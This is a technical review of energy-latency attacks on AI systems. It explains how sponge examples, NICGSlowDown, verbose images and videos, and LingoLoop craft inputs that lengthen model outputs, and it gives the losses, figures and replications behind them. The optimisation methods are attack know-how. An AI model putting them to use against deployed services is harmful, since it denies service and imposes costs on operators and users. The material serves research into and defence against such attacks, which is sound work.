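# Energy-latency attacks on multimodal language models and LiDAR perception

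## Why some inputs cost more to process than others

An energy-latency attack makes an AI system spend more time or energy on an input than it normally would, whether or not the system's answer changes. The attacker does not need to send more data. A crafted photograph can have the same number of pixels as the original and look the same to a person, yet cause a model to write a much longer description. This matters when somebody pays for the computation, when the system runs on a battery, or when a late answer is useless, as it can be in a car that has to brake. Researchers have built such attacks against many kinds of neural network. Multimodal language models, which take images or video as well as text, share a weakness with the detectors that find cars and pedestrians in a self-driving vehicle's laser scans, although the two kinds of system look quite different.

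### Availability and the single costly input

Security engineers distinguish integrity, which is whether a system's response is correct, from availability, which is whether the response comes in time. Most work on adversarial inputs concerns integrity, such as slightly altering an image so that a classifier names the wrong object. An energy-latency attack targets availability, and the answer may still be correct. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, point out that a monitor that checks only the quality of the answers may then miss the attack. In some of the experiments below, the attack harms both integrity and availability.

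The familiar way to make a service unavailable is to flood it with requests, so operators limit how many each user may send and reject oversized ones. An energy-latency attack can pass both filters because it uses a request of ordinary size that makes the model do a large amount of computation. Gu and colleagues compare it to older attacks on hash tables and regular expressions, in which a short, well-formed string forces a program down its slowest path. An attacker can combine the two methods by sending many such requests at once, but they call for different defences, because limiting the number of requests does not reduce the computation each one takes.

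### Where the computation goes

A multimodal language model answers a question about an image in stages. An image encoder first turns the pixels into a series of vectors, which are lists of numbers that the language model can handle much as it handles words. The language model processes these vectors together with the prompt text, then writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each decoding step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text so far and runs again. It stops when it picks the end-of-sequence (EOS) token or reaches the output cap, the largest number of tokens the operator allows for one request.

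For a given model, image size and prompt, the first two stages take about the same time and energy whatever the image shows, but the time and energy needed to write the answer depend on its length. If the answer has N tokens, the total time is roughly a fixed amount plus N times the duration of one step. *Energy-Latency Manipulation of Multi-modal Large Language Models via Verbose Samples* (Gao, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured this on models that read images and on models that read video, and found that both energy and response time rose approximately linearly with the length of the answer. N depends on the image because the image influences whether the model continues or stops after each token.

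LiDAR is a sensor that sends out laser pulses and times their reflections, and the set of 3D points it records in one sweep is called a point cloud. A LiDAR detector typically sorts these points into grid cells, runs a neural network over the cells, and proposes candidate boxes, each marking a possible car, cyclist or pedestrian with a confidence score. Several boxes usually land on the same object, so a final step, non-maximum suppression (NMS), keeps the highest-scoring boxes and discards those that overlap them. NMS takes more computation as the number of boxes grows, and a manipulated point cloud can produce far more boxes than the modest number that a street scene with a handful of vehicles should produce.

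### How an attacker finds a costly input

Few inputs that take unusually large amounts of energy or time to process occur by chance, and an attacker usually wants one that looks normal. The standard approach is to start with an ordinary input and search for the small change, called a perturbation, that most increases the energy or time the victim's system needs, while staying within a set size limit. One common limit, the L-infinity norm, restricts how much any single pixel may change. Another, the L2 norm, restricts the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which lets a few pixels change more if the rest stay the same.

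Projected gradient descent is the standard method for problems of this form. The attacker computes the gradient of an objective with respect to the pixels, which measures how a tiny change in each pixel would raise or lower the objective. They then take a small step in the direction that improves the objective. If the total change to the image now exceeds the size limit, they project the image back to the nearest permitted one. They repeat this process many times. In an energy-latency attack, the attacker wants to increase the number of tokens or boxes, but this is a whole number that either jumps or stays the same as the pixels change, so it has no useful gradient. The attacker needs a smooth substitute, such as the probability of the EOS token, and much of the inventive work in this field goes into choosing it.

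Computing a gradient requires access to the model's weights, called white-box access. An attacker with black-box access does not have the weights, but may be able to send queries, time the replies, and search by trial and error. An attacker who cannot do that has to craft the input on a different model and hope it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target.

### Measuring the extra cost

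Latency is the time from the request to the response. Energy is power multiplied by time, and a chip draws some power, called static power, even while it does nothing useful. A longer run therefore uses more energy even if the chip works no harder. Most of the experiments on GPUs estimate energy by reading the card's reported power draw through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML) and adding up the readings over a run. The result covers the GPU, not the whole server. Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Sponge Examples*, cite an evaluation that found NVML quite accurate, with some instability when the power swings between high and low or when software samples it very often. They found it too coarse for a model that finishes in a few milliseconds.

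The amplification factor is the number of tokens, the time or the energy used to process the attacked input, divided by the same measure for a comparable normal input. It therefore depends on which normal inputs are chosen. Gu and colleagues ask that they match the attacked input in model, settings, hardware and load. As the baseline, they use the median over a set of normal inputs, or the clean original if the attacker started from one. The factor also differs between measures for the same attack. It is usually smaller for time than for tokens, because the total time includes stages whose duration is fixed. Papers often report a percentage increase instead, and an increase of 400% is a factor of five.

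### Sponge examples

Shumailov and colleagues introduced the idea of sponge examples, which are inputs that soak up energy. They observed that hardware and software designers optimise for the average case, and that every optimisation creates a gap between the average input and the worst one. They identified two ways to exploit this gap.

One way to increase a language model's computation is to make it process more tokens. The tokeniser represents common words with few tokens and breaks unfamiliar strings into more pieces. In one example, "Athazagoraphobia" becomes four tokens, but the same word with one letter mistyped becomes seven. A translation model reads these tokens and then generates a translation that has no fixed length, so an unusual input can increase the number of tokens in both the input and the output without containing more characters.

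To find such inputs the team used a genetic algorithm. It starts with a pool of random texts, estimates or measures what each one costs, keeps the costliest, then mixes and mutates them to make the next pool. The results for GPU energy, as multiples of the energy for natural text of the same length, varied a great deal:

| Task and input length | Random text | Sponge example |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical, 15 characters | 1.06× | 1.11× |
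| Working out what a pronoun refers to, 50 characters | 13.50× | 26.64× |
| English to French translation (2014 task), 15 characters | 2.72× | 4.32× |
| English to German translation (2018 task), 15 characters | 1.36× | 30.81× |

The widely repeated figure of a 30-fold increase is correct for several of the translation models at the bottom of this table but quite wrong for the first row. Even random text, which requires no search, multiplied the energy used on one task by more than thirteen.

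Sponge examples were much less effective when transferred to other models than when used on the model they were designed for. Examples that raised the GPU energy of one English-to-German translator about 41-fold raised that of three other translators by factors between 1.75 and 2.8. Querying the target directly worked better. Shumailov and colleagues searched for slow 50-character inputs to Microsoft's Azure translation service, guided only by response time, and raised that time from 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds. The service was returning translations thousands of characters long. Six seconds is a long time for 50 characters, but the increase is 6,000-fold largely because the normal response was so short. Against a normal response of 100 milliseconds, it would be 60-fold. The team reported the weakness to Microsoft, and the finding applies to the service as it was at the time.

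The second route is to reduce the number of zeros in the network's calculations. Many vision networks pass their intermediate values, called activations, through a function named ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Some specialised chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) reports that one early design of this kind halved the energy use of several networks. An image that leaves fewer zeros removes this saving. The attack has no effect on hardware that does not skip zeros, and Gu and colleagues note that ordinary GPU software generally does not skip them.

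Shumailov and colleagues reported that their attack images required only 1 to 3% more energy than natural images on image classifiers. They measured this in a simulator of a zero-skipping chip because the difference was too small to observe reliably on a GPU. In the simulator, skipping zeros cut the energy use of ResNet-18, a common classifier, by about 13% on natural images. An image that left no zeros to skip could therefore require at most about 15% more energy than a natural one.

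Studies disagree somewhat on whether even the small effect can be reproduced. Gu and colleagues report that the later work on SkipSponge, an attack that edits the parameters of a trained model, found increases of at most about 3% on image classifiers and could not reproduce the original results. However, Müller and Quiring (2024), in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, rebuilt both of the original methods for images and got average activation densities (the share of values that are not zero) within about 0.04 of the published ones. They measured only density, so their results don't show how much energy or time the attack adds.

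The gradient-based version of the attack maximises the L2 norm of the activations. Cinà and colleagues object that this makes the activations larger without making more of them nonzero, and the chip's workload depends on how many are nonzero. Müller and Quiring found that the optimisation had been producing flat, evenly coloured images. Filters that detect patterns give responses near zero on such images. Batch normalisation then shifts the responses slightly, more often up than down. Because the responses are so close together, a small upward shift makes nearly all of them positive, and ReLU leaves positive values unchanged. On ResNet-18, images of almost uniform colour, drawn at random with no optimisation, reached an activation density (the share of activations that are nonzero) of 0.71, compared with 0.67 for the rebuilt gradient attack and 0.59 for ordinary photographs.

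Reducing the number of zeros in a model's activations raised energy use by a few per cent on special hardware, while increasing the number of tokens raised it by a factor of ten or more on ordinary GPUs. The later attacks on multimodal models also increase the number of tokens.

### Delaying the end of a caption

Vision models became vulnerable in the same way once they began to generate text. *NICGSlowDown* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2022) attacked image captioning, in which an encoder processes a picture and a decoder writes a sentence about it word by word. The models were small by present standards, but they had the essential feature, a decoder that runs until it emits EOS or hits a cap.

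The attack's objective has two parts. The first lowers the score of the EOS token at every position in the caption. This works slowly by itself because each word depends on the words before it, so a caption that begins in the usual way tends to end in the usual place. The second part therefore lowers the scores of the words the model would otherwise have chosen, to steer it away from its usual caption. A penalty limits the change to the image, which the team judged by their own inspection to be too small for a person to notice.

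The experiments covered four captioning models and two public collections of photographs. In the strongest case, the number of decoder calls rose by 483.86%. The abstract gives this figure as the increase in latency, but in the detailed results, latency on the same model rose by 290% on a GPU and 199% on a CPU. In the weakest case, on another model and with the L-infinity limit, decoder calls rose by 115% and GPU latency by 55%. Conventional attacks that aim to cause wrong answers sometimes lengthened the captions and sometimes shortened them.

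The cap on caption length probably limited the largest increase, 483.86%. Chen and colleagues allowed captions of up to 60 tokens because the longest in the training data had 53. The increase stayed the same to two decimal places when they varied the balance between the parts of their objective a hundredfold, as expected if nearly every attacked caption reached the cap. If 60 tokens was about 5.8 times the normal length, a normal caption had about ten tokens, which is plausible for a one-sentence description. The same images might have produced longer captions under a higher cap, while a cap of 20 would have limited them to about twice the normal length.

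The attack badly degraded the captions as well as slowing them down. BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a caption matches ones written by people, fell by 69 to 100%. Chen and colleagues assumed white-box access throughout and did not test whether the attack transfers to other models.

Text prompts alone can also make language models produce longer answers. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys this research and distinguishes answers that stay on the task but run far longer than is useful from answers that drift off it and repeat without ending. Crabs, an attack that needs no access to the model's weights, produces the first kind by asking questions that branch into many sub-questions. Engorgio interferes with the tokens that would end the answer, and LoopLLM searches for prompts that make the model repeat itself. Reasoning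 models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, give attackers even more opportunity to lengthen the output, because they can produce long, redundant reasoning about a sum as simple as 2+3 even without an attack. According to the survey, most of this research still assumes white-box access, which makes the risk to commercial services hard to judge.

### A count that the input controls

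Gu and colleagues call the common mechanism intermediate-work amplification. The computation in one stage of the system depends on how many items reach it or how many times it runs. That number depends on the content of the input rather than being fixed in advance by the designers, so whoever supplies the input can increase it. In a multimodal language model, the items are tokens, and computation rises roughly in proportion to their number. In a LiDAR detector, the items are candidate boxes, and the computation for non-maximum suppression can rise faster than their number. An operator can cap either count, but the cap's effect depends heavily on whether it applies before or after that stage.

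## Verbose images and videos: delaying the end of a model's answer

A verbose image is a picture with a perturbation that makes a multimodal language model write a much longer answer. *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method for images, and Gao and colleagues extended it to video in April 2024. Because energy use and response time rise roughly linearly with the length of the answer, the researchers could target the number of tokens and ignore hardware details.

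In the main experiments, the attacker has white-box access, computes a separate perturbation for each picture, and may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The prompt stays the same. Gao and colleagues replaced the number of tokens with three smooth losses, which are quantities that the attacker tries to minimise together.

### Three losses in place of a token count

The EOS loss is the average probability of the EOS token over the whole answer. If the answer has N tokens, and pᵢ is the probability of EOS at position i, then

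L₁ = (1/N) Σ pᵢ

where the sum runs over all N positions. The average covers every position because these models draw their tokens partly at random, so nobody can know in advance where an answer will end. A simplified case shows why a small change can matter a great deal. If the chance of stopping were the same at every step, a chance of 10% would give answers of ten tokens on average, and a chance of 0.5% would give answers of two hundred. In a real caption the chance is close to zero in the middle of a phrase and high once the sentence is complete, so most of the effect has to come from the few places where the caption could reasonably end.

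As with *NICGSlowDown*, the attack must also steer the model away from its usual caption. *NICGSlowDown* did so by targeting the particular words of that caption, which is awkward for a model that samples its words, because the caption differs from one run to the next. Gao and colleagues therefore used an uncertainty loss, which does not refer to any particular word:

L₂ = Σ D(fᵢ, U)

Here fᵢ is the model's probability distribution over its whole vocabulary at position i, U is the uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. For a vocabulary of V tokens, D(fᵢ, U) equals log V minus the entropy of fᵢ. Minimizing the uncertainty loss therefore raises the entropy, so that no token is much more likely than the others and the model is more likely to depart from its usual caption.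 EOS is the most likely token where a caption would normally end, so flattening the distribution there also directly reduces the probability of stopping.

The diversity loss concerns the model's hidden states, the vectors of internal values that it computes for each token. Let gᵢ be the hidden state for token i, and let G be the matrix with these vectors as its rows. Then

L₃ = −‖G‖∗

where ‖G‖∗ is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. What Gao and colleagues want to increase is the rank of G, which is the number of independent directions among its rows. If all the hidden states pointed the same way, the rank would be one. But the rank, like the number of tokens, has no useful gradient, and maximising it exactly is computationally intractable. The nuclear norm is the usual smooth stand-in. It is an imperfect one, because it also grows when the vectors become longer without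 pointing in new directions.

For video, Gao and colleagues kept the EOS loss and the uncertainty loss but applied the diversity loss to the input frames. The models receive eight frames from each clip and compute a feature vector for each frame. Neighbouring frames usually show almost the same scene, so their features are similar and the models can merge them into one short description. The video version of the diversity loss, L₃, is minus the nuclear norm of the matrix of frame features. Minimising it pushes the frames' features apart, as if the clip showed several unrelated scenes. For video, the size limit applies to the average change over the eight frames, so one frame may change by more than the limit if others change by less.

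### Why the weights change during the search

The attacker minimises a weighted sum of the three losses, λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + λ₃L₃. The weights are difficult to choose because the losses differ widely in size. L₁ is an average probability, so it cannot exceed one, and it approaches zero as the attack succeeds. L₂ adds a term for every token, so it can reach the thousands for an answer of several hundred tokens. Without weights that correct for this difference, the uncertainty loss L₂ would far outweigh the EOS loss L₁.

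Gao and colleagues recompute the weights at every step t:

λₖ(t) = |L₂| / (|Lₖ| × Tₖ(t)), with Tₖ(t) = aₖ ln t + bₖ

The ratio |L₂| / |Lₖ| brings each loss to the scale of L₂, so a loss that has almost vanished still has some influence. The function Tₖ contains a logarithm, so it shifts the balance between the losses quickly at first and more slowly later in the search. A momentum term mixes each new weight with the previous ones to smooth sudden jumps.

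The balance between the three losses matters more than it would in ordinary gradient descent, because each step uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every colour value up or down by the same fixed amount. Doubling the weight of a single loss used alone would change nothing, but when the three losses conflict, their weights determine which one sets the direction of each change.

In experiments on BLIP-2, one of the image models, with photographs from ImageNet, the three losses without the time-dependent term or momentum produced answers averaging 145 tokens. The uncertainty loss alone produced an average of 161. Adding the time-dependent term to the three losses raised their average to 231 tokens, adding momentum instead raised it to 215, and adding both raised it to 251. At least on these photographs, combining the losses worked better than using the best one alone only when the weights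 were also adjusted.

### How much longer the answers became

Gao and colleagues tested four image models and three video models. The smallest image model, BLIP, has 224 million parameters. BLIP-2 contains a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, and InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 both contain Vicuna, a language model with 7 billion. Each image model described 1,000 photographs from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and 1,000 from ImageNet. The video models, VideoChat-2, Video-Vicuna and Video-LLaMA, also contain language models with 7 billion parameters. They described 500 clips from each of two collections, MSVD and TGIF. The output cap was 512 tokens for all models, and the results are averages over three runs because the sampling is random.

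Verbose images made the answers 7.87 times longer on MS-COCO and 8.56 times longer on ImageNet. Verbose videos made them 4.04 times longer on MSVD and 4.14 times longer on TGIF. These figures combine models that responded very differently. The table gives the average answer length and the amplification factors for each model, using MS-COCO for the image models and MSVD for the video models.

| Model | Ordinary answer (tokens) | Attacked answer (tokens) | Length | Time | Energy |
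|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 10.0 | 318.7 | 31.8× | 24.4× | 42.8× |
| BLIP-2 | 8.8 | 226.7 | 25.7× | 20.4× | 20.0× |
| InstructBLIP | 63.8 | 140.4 | 2.2× | 2.1× | 2.1× |
| MiniGPT-4 | 45.3 | 321.4 | 7.1× | 6.5× | 6.4× |
| VideoChat-2 | 14.0 | 165.8 | 11.9× | 7.5× | 8.6× |
| Video-Vicuna | 77.2 | 263.0 | 3.4× | 3.5× | 3.5× |
| Video-LLaMA | 59.5 | 180.0 | 3.0× | 3.4× | 4.1× |

The 7.87 figure is the average answer length under attack across the four image models (252 tokens) divided by their average ordinary length (32 tokens). Only MiniGPT-4 has a factor very close to 7.87. Averaging the four models' factors instead would have given 16.7.

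Much of the spread comes from differences in the length of the models' ordinary answers. BLIP and BLIP-2 normally write a single short sentence, so almost any long answer is a large multiple of it, while MiniGPT-4 normally writes about 45 tokens. The attack added a similar number of tokens to MiniGPT-4's answers (276) and BLIP's (309), but this made them 7 and 32 times as long, respectively. InstructBLIP was harder to attack by either measure, and its answers grew by only 77 tokens. Gao and colleagues suggest that the models differ because of their architecture, training and size, but they did not test these separately.

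Answer lengths for individual pictures also varied widely around these averages. BLIP's answers under attack had a standard deviation of 208 tokens, compared with 2 for its ordinary captions. Gao and colleagues plotted the lengths and found two peaks, one of long answers and one of short ones. On BLIP and BLIP-2, the short answers mostly came from failed attacks. On InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, many of them were apologies for being unable to describe the image, so the attack had spoiled the answer without making it long.

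Random noise of the same size hardly changed the answer length, so the effect depends on the search. Two earlier methods, adapted to the same models and limits, gave intermediate results. On BLIP-2, the method from *Sponge Examples* produced answers of 23 tokens and *NICGSlowDown* produced 104, compared with 227 for verbose images. The advantage was smaller on MiniGPT-4, where the three methods produced 220, 233 and 321 tokens respectively. For video, the advantage depended heavily on the model. Verbose videos produced 166 tokens on VideoChat-2, compared with 30 for *NICGSlowDown*, but on Video-LLaMA the two produced 180 and 173.

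The factor was larger for tasks that need only brief answers. When BLIP-2 answered questions about pictures instead of describing them, its answers grew from 6.4 to 272 tokens, a factor of 42. In a related test of visual reasoning, they grew from 5.7 to 280 tokens. Images made using one model also lengthened other models' answers, though usually by less.

### The energy of one extra token

The BLIP-2 results on MS-COCO are a convenient example of how the measures are related. The average answer grew from 8.82 to 226.72 tokens, the response time from 0.39 to 7.97 seconds, and the GPU energy from 16.08 to 321.59 joules. The 217.9 extra tokens therefore needed 305.5 extra joules, or about 1.4 joules each. At that rate the 8.82 tokens of the ordinary answer account for about 12.4 of its 16.08 joules. The remaining 3.7 joules are a fixed cost, mainly for encoding the picture and processing the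 prompt:

energy ≈ 3.7 J + 1.4 J × N

Energy rose by a factor of 20 while length rose by a factor of 25.7 because part of the energy is fixed, and the attack does not increase that part. It makes up 23% of the energy for the ordinary answer but only about 1% for the attacked one. Response time behaves the same way, with about 35 milliseconds per token and less than a tenth of a second of fixed time.

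Any two points lie on a straight line, so the formula needs checking against other measurements. In three further runs on the same model and dataset, with different output caps, the attacked answers averaged 62, 109 and 418 tokens. The formula predicts 90, 157 and 589 joules for these runs, and Gao and colleagues measured 91, 164 and 586.

The value of 1.4 joules per token applies only to this model and set-up. The same calculation gives 2.1 joules for InstructBLIP and 6.5 for MiniGPT-4, although both use a Vicuna language model of the same size. MiniGPT-4 also took five times as long per token. The software that ran it is a more likely cause than the model itself, because MiniGPT-4 ran faster in a later study. Ni, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Resource-Exhaustion Attacks on Vision-Language Models via Joint Pixel-Prompt Optimization*, ran it on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics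 card, where an ordinary answer of 53 words took 3.8 seconds. In the 2024 experiments, an ordinary answer of 45 tokens took 10.4 seconds on an A100, a data-centre card.

The energy figures also depend on how the power was read. Ni and colleagues take one power reading from NVML at the end of each answer, average the readings over repeated runs, and multiply by the average response time. They say they took the end-of-answer reading from the work on verbose images. With this method, energy rises in proportion to time as long as the power reading stays about the same. The straight line for energy therefore largely repeats the straight line for time and is little independent evidence for it.

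When the power reading rises during an attack, energy can grow by a larger factor than length, as it did for BLIP. Dividing BLIP's energy by its response time gives 45 watts for ordinary captions and 79 watts for attacked ones. An ordinary BLIP caption takes a fifth of a second, which may be too short for the card's power reading to catch up with the load. If so, the baseline energy is understated and the energy factor of 42.8 is too high. BLIP-2's factor is more trustworthy because the implied power is about 40 watts in both cases. Ni and colleagues measured over four times as many joules for BLIP-2 on their own card, for both ordinary and attacked answers, but their energy factor was 21, close to the 20 found in 2024.

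Making a verbose image takes far more energy than answering it. For BLIP-2, searching for one image took 442 seconds and 67,231 joules. Each attacked request adds about 306 joules, so the image would have to be used about 220 times before the victim's extra energy use exceeded the energy spent making it. The search takes longer on newer models. Ni and colleagues needed about 80 minutes per image for Qwen2.5-VL and 2.4 hours for LLaVA-NeXT, both with 7 billion parameters. This may not matter to an attacker who can reuse an image or has cheap computation, but an attacker who wants the victim to spend more than they do would have to plan for it.

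### Which losses did the work

Gao and colleagues repeated the attack with every combination of losses, on BLIP-2 for images and on VideoChat-2 for video. The table gives the average answer length in tokens, again for MS-COCO and MSVD. The diversity loss applies to hidden states in the image column and to frame features in the video column.

| Losses used | BLIP-2, images | VideoChat-2, videos |
|---|---|---|
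| None (ordinary input) | 8.8 | 14.0 |
| EOS | 119.5 | 27.7 |
| Uncertainty | 139.5 | 119.9 |
| Diversity | 104.0 | 92.0 |
| EOS and uncertainty | 178.0 | 127.0 |
| EOS and diversity | 150.8 | 102.2 |
| Uncertainty and diversity | 176.5 | 133.2 |
| All three | 226.7 | 165.8 |

Only the EOS loss directly targets stopping, but the uncertainty loss lengthened answers more on both models. Even the diversity loss, which uses no probabilities, made BLIP-2's answers almost twelve times longer. A plausible reason is that the models have learned to stop after a complete and coherent description, so anything that prevents them from producing one also delays the end. This would also fit the video results, since the EOS loss only doubled the length of VideoChat-2's answers, but they grew far longer when its frames seemed inconsistent with one another.

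Each loss added to the effect of the other two, so the three are not redundant. However, this was tested on only one model of each kind, and VideoChat-2 was the model on which verbose videos had by far their largest advantage over earlier methods. The frame-feature loss may contribute much less on Video-LLaMA, where *NICGSlowDown* did nearly as well as verbose videos.

The length of the attacked answers also depended on how the model chose its tokens. The main experiments used nucleus sampling, which draws each token at random from the smallest set of candidates that together hold 90% of the probability. Under this method, the attacked answers from BLIP-2 were 227 tokens long. They grew to 324 tokens with greedy search, which always takes the most likely token, and to 437 with beam search, which keeps several partial answers and extends the most promising ones. The main results therefore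 do not come from the setting most favourable to the attacker. Greedy search probably helps the attack because the answer can end only when EOS is the most likely token, whereas random sampling will eventually pick EOS in a long answer even if its probability is only moderate.

Larger perturbations lengthened the answers further. When Gao and colleagues varied the limit on how much each colour value could change, BLIP-2's answers averaged 92 tokens at a limit of 2, 227 at the standard limit of 8, and 287 at 32. They estimated how visible the changes were with LPIPS, which measures how different two images look and is zero for identical images. The scores at those three limits were 0.004, 0.036 and 0.161. VideoChat-2 was much more sensitive to the limit. Its answers averaged 27 tokens at a limit of 2, 166 at 8, and 508 at 32, almost the cap. The LPIPS score for video at the standard limit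 was 0.382, about ten times the score for images. Part of this gap may come from adding up the scores of the eight frames, since the video score at a limit of 32 was 1.6, which would be unusually high for a single pair of images.

### Why a verbose image does poorly in a video

An attacker could put verbose images into a clip instead of using the video-specific method, but in Gao and colleagues' tests on VideoChat-2 this lengthened answers less. The model's ordinary answers to MSVD clips average 14 tokens. Turning one randomly chosen frame into a verbose image raised the average to 71, and joining eight verbose images, one made from each frame, raised it to 105. A verbose video, whose frames are optimised together, raised it to 166.

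*VidDoS* (2026), a later attack on video models, offers the explanation that these models combine information across time when they compress frames into features, which tends to filter out a perturbation in only one frame as if it were noise. Eight separately computed perturbations have a related weakness. The search does not coordinate them, so one may cancel another's effect on the combined features.

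Another test separates the effect of the loss from the effect of optimising the frames jointly. Gao and colleagues optimised whole videos but replaced the frame-feature loss with the hidden-state loss from verbose images. The answers averaged 134 tokens on MSVD and 176 on TGIF, compared with 105 and 127 for eight separate verbose images and 166 and 198 for the full video method. Both changes therefore lengthened the answers, and on TGIF joint optimisation added more tokens than the frame-feature loss did.

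Video models also have a larger fixed processing time, which weakens the attack's effect on response time. A calculation like the one for BLIP-2 suggests that VideoChat-2 spends about 1.9 seconds on each clip regardless of the length of the answer, or 40% of its ordinary response time of 4.8 seconds. The attack made its answers 11.9 times longer but its response time only 7.5 times longer.

### Invented objects in the answers

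The attack often changes the answer's content noticeably, even though the perturbation may be hard to see in the image. For a photograph that BLIP normally captions "A cat looking at a television screen turned on," the attacked answer mentioned bears, pizzas, a bus and a person with a calculator. For a picture of motorcyclists on a track, BLIP-2 gave the date and round number of a race, neither of which could have been read from the original photograph.

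Gao and colleagues measured this with CHAIR, which compares the objects mentioned in a caption with those in the picture. On MS-COCO, the share of mentioned objects that were not in the picture rose from 11% to 80% for BLIP, from 12% to 52% for BLIP-2, from 24% to 56% for InstructBLIP and from 19% to 47% for MiniGPT-4. The increases for video were smaller and started from a higher level. On MSVD, the share rose from 28% to 37% for VideoChat-2, from 40% to 54% for Video-Vicuna and from 46% to 64% for Video-LLaMA. The absolute percentages are uncertain. For the images, a segmentation model called SEEM listed the objects in each picture, so any object it missed would count as invented.

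It is less clear whether the invented objects cause the length or result from it. Gao and colleagues suggest that the attack leads the models to mention absent objects, which makes the answers longer. They also found that the image regions that most influenced the answer, as estimated by Grad-CAM, were spread over the whole image instead of concentrated on one object. But a model that cannot stop will eventually run out of real objects to mention, which would produce the same statistics. Comparing attacked answers with ordinary answers of a similar length would help to separate the two explanations, but Gao and colleagues applied CHAIR to attacked answers and much shorter ordinary ones.

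Ni and colleagues made a similar comparison, but they looked at general quality rather than invented objects. They had OpenAI's language model GPT-5.5 score answers from five image models. For relevance, ordinary answers scored 4.49, answers to a long, neutral request for a fuller description scored 4.29, and answers to verbose images scored 2.82. For redundancy, where a higher score is worse, the same three groups scored 1.43, 2.04 and 4.08. Models can evidently write more about a picture while staying relevant, so length alone does not explain the poor quality of the attacked answers.

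A person reading such answers would soon notice that something was wrong, so verbose images are less stealthy than an energy-latency attack could be. But a service that passes its answers straight to another program may not notice, and the GPU has already done the work by the time anyone reads them. The signs may also become subtler as language models improve. Gao and colleagues observed that the models built on Vicuna responded to verbose images with more fluent and logical text than BLIP and BLIP-2 did. In one example, InstructBLIP was given a picture of a living room and wrote a tidy description of a two-level apartment, and nothing in the style revealed the attack.

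### Results on newer models

The four image models date from 2022 and 2023, and all seven models are small and old by the standards of 2026. Later researchers have used verbose images mainly as a baseline for their own attacks, so they have little reason to make the older method look strong. Their results are still useful because they cover newer models.

The closest replication is by Ni and colleagues, who used the published code with the same perturbation limit, output cap and sampling method. They counted words instead of tokens, so only the factors by which output length increased are comparable with those from 2024. The table shows their results on MS-COCO.

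| Model | Ordinary answer (words) | Attacked answer (words) | Length | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 8.4 | 211.6 | 25.3× | 28.7× |
| InstructBLIP | 50.1 | 129.8 | 2.6× | 2.9× |
| MiniGPT-4 | 52.6 | 314.3 | 6.0× | 5.7× |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 85.5 | 233.4 | 2.7× | 1.7× |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 80.2 | 252.5 | 3.1× | 2.4× |

The original results replicated well for the three older models, including the large gap between BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2.5-VL, the two newer models, were still vulnerable, but their factors of increase were near the bottom of the original range. Their response times roughly doubled, compared with a twentyfold increase for BLIP-2.

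*ChronoPatch* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested verbose images on still newer models, but its results are less directly comparable because it confined the perturbation to 5% of the picture's area, whereas the original method can alter every pixel. On MS-COCO, the images lengthened answers by 58% for LLaVA-1.5, 84% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 60% for InternVL3-8B, but by only 4% for a larger version of BLIP. The original BLIP's answers had become 32 times longer without the restriction, so perturbing the whole picture would probably lengthen the other three models' answers by more than these figures.

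The percentages also look modest because newer models write longer answers to begin with. Qwen3-VL-8B's ordinary answers averaged about 395 tokens, and Xing and colleagues capped answers at 1,024, so no attack could have made them more than 2.6 times longer on average. The attack left 95% of the picture untouched and still raised the average to 727 tokens. That increase of about 330 tokens is slightly more than the 309 the attack added to BLIP's captions in 2024.

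## Repetition, length targets and hidden text in later attacks on multimodal models

Verbose images lengthen answers, but many answers still end well before the output cap. Attacks published in 2025 and 2026 try to reach the cap, and each adds a different way to prolong generation.

### Why a long answer is hard to sustain

An answer reaches the cap only if the model doesn't end it sooner. If an attack cut the chance of stopping after each sentence to 5%, about 60% of answers would continue beyond ten sentences, but only 8% would continue beyond fifty. A cap of 1,024 tokens holds roughly fifty sentences.

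One fixed perturbation has to keep the EOS probability low at all of these points. Its influence probably weakens as the answer grows, because the model chooses each token based on the image, the prompt and the text it has already written, and only that text gets longer. Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) also point out in *An Image Is Worth Ten Thousand Words* that the EOS loss uses the probabilities the model computed for one particular answer. Changing the image changes the answer, so those probabilities are little help in predicting where the new one will end.

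In *LingoLoop Attack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran verbose images against Qwen2.5-VL-3B under four caps on output tokens. On MS-COCO photographs, the average answer had 179 tokens with a cap of 256, 252 with 512, 328 with 1,024 and 635 with 2,048. On average, answers filled 70% of the smallest cap but only 31% of the largest. The four averages probably come from a separate search for images under each cap, not from one set of images. With fixed images and deterministic decoding, raising the cap from 1,024 to 2,048 could add at most twice as many tokens as raising it from 512 to 1,024, but it added four times as many.

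### LingoLoop: where sentences end, and how loops begin

EOS often follows a punctuation mark and seldom follows an adjective. Fu and colleagues measured this by having the model describe 5,000 images from each of two collections and averaging the EOS probability after each part of speech. They then weighted the EOS loss accordingly:

L = (1/N) Σ wᵢpᵢ

As in the loss for verbose images, pᵢ is the probability of EOS at position i. The weight wᵢ is large if the token just before position i belongs to a part of speech that EOS often follows. This focuses the search on positions where the answer could plausibly stop.

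A second loss, the average L2 norm of the generated tokens' hidden states across all the model's layers, encourages repetition. Fu and colleagues reason that a model writes varied text because its hidden states keep changing, so confining them to a small region should make it repeat itself. The diversity loss used in verbose images instead spreads the hidden states out. Both methods lengthen answers, so the variety of the hidden states cannot by itself determine when a model stops.

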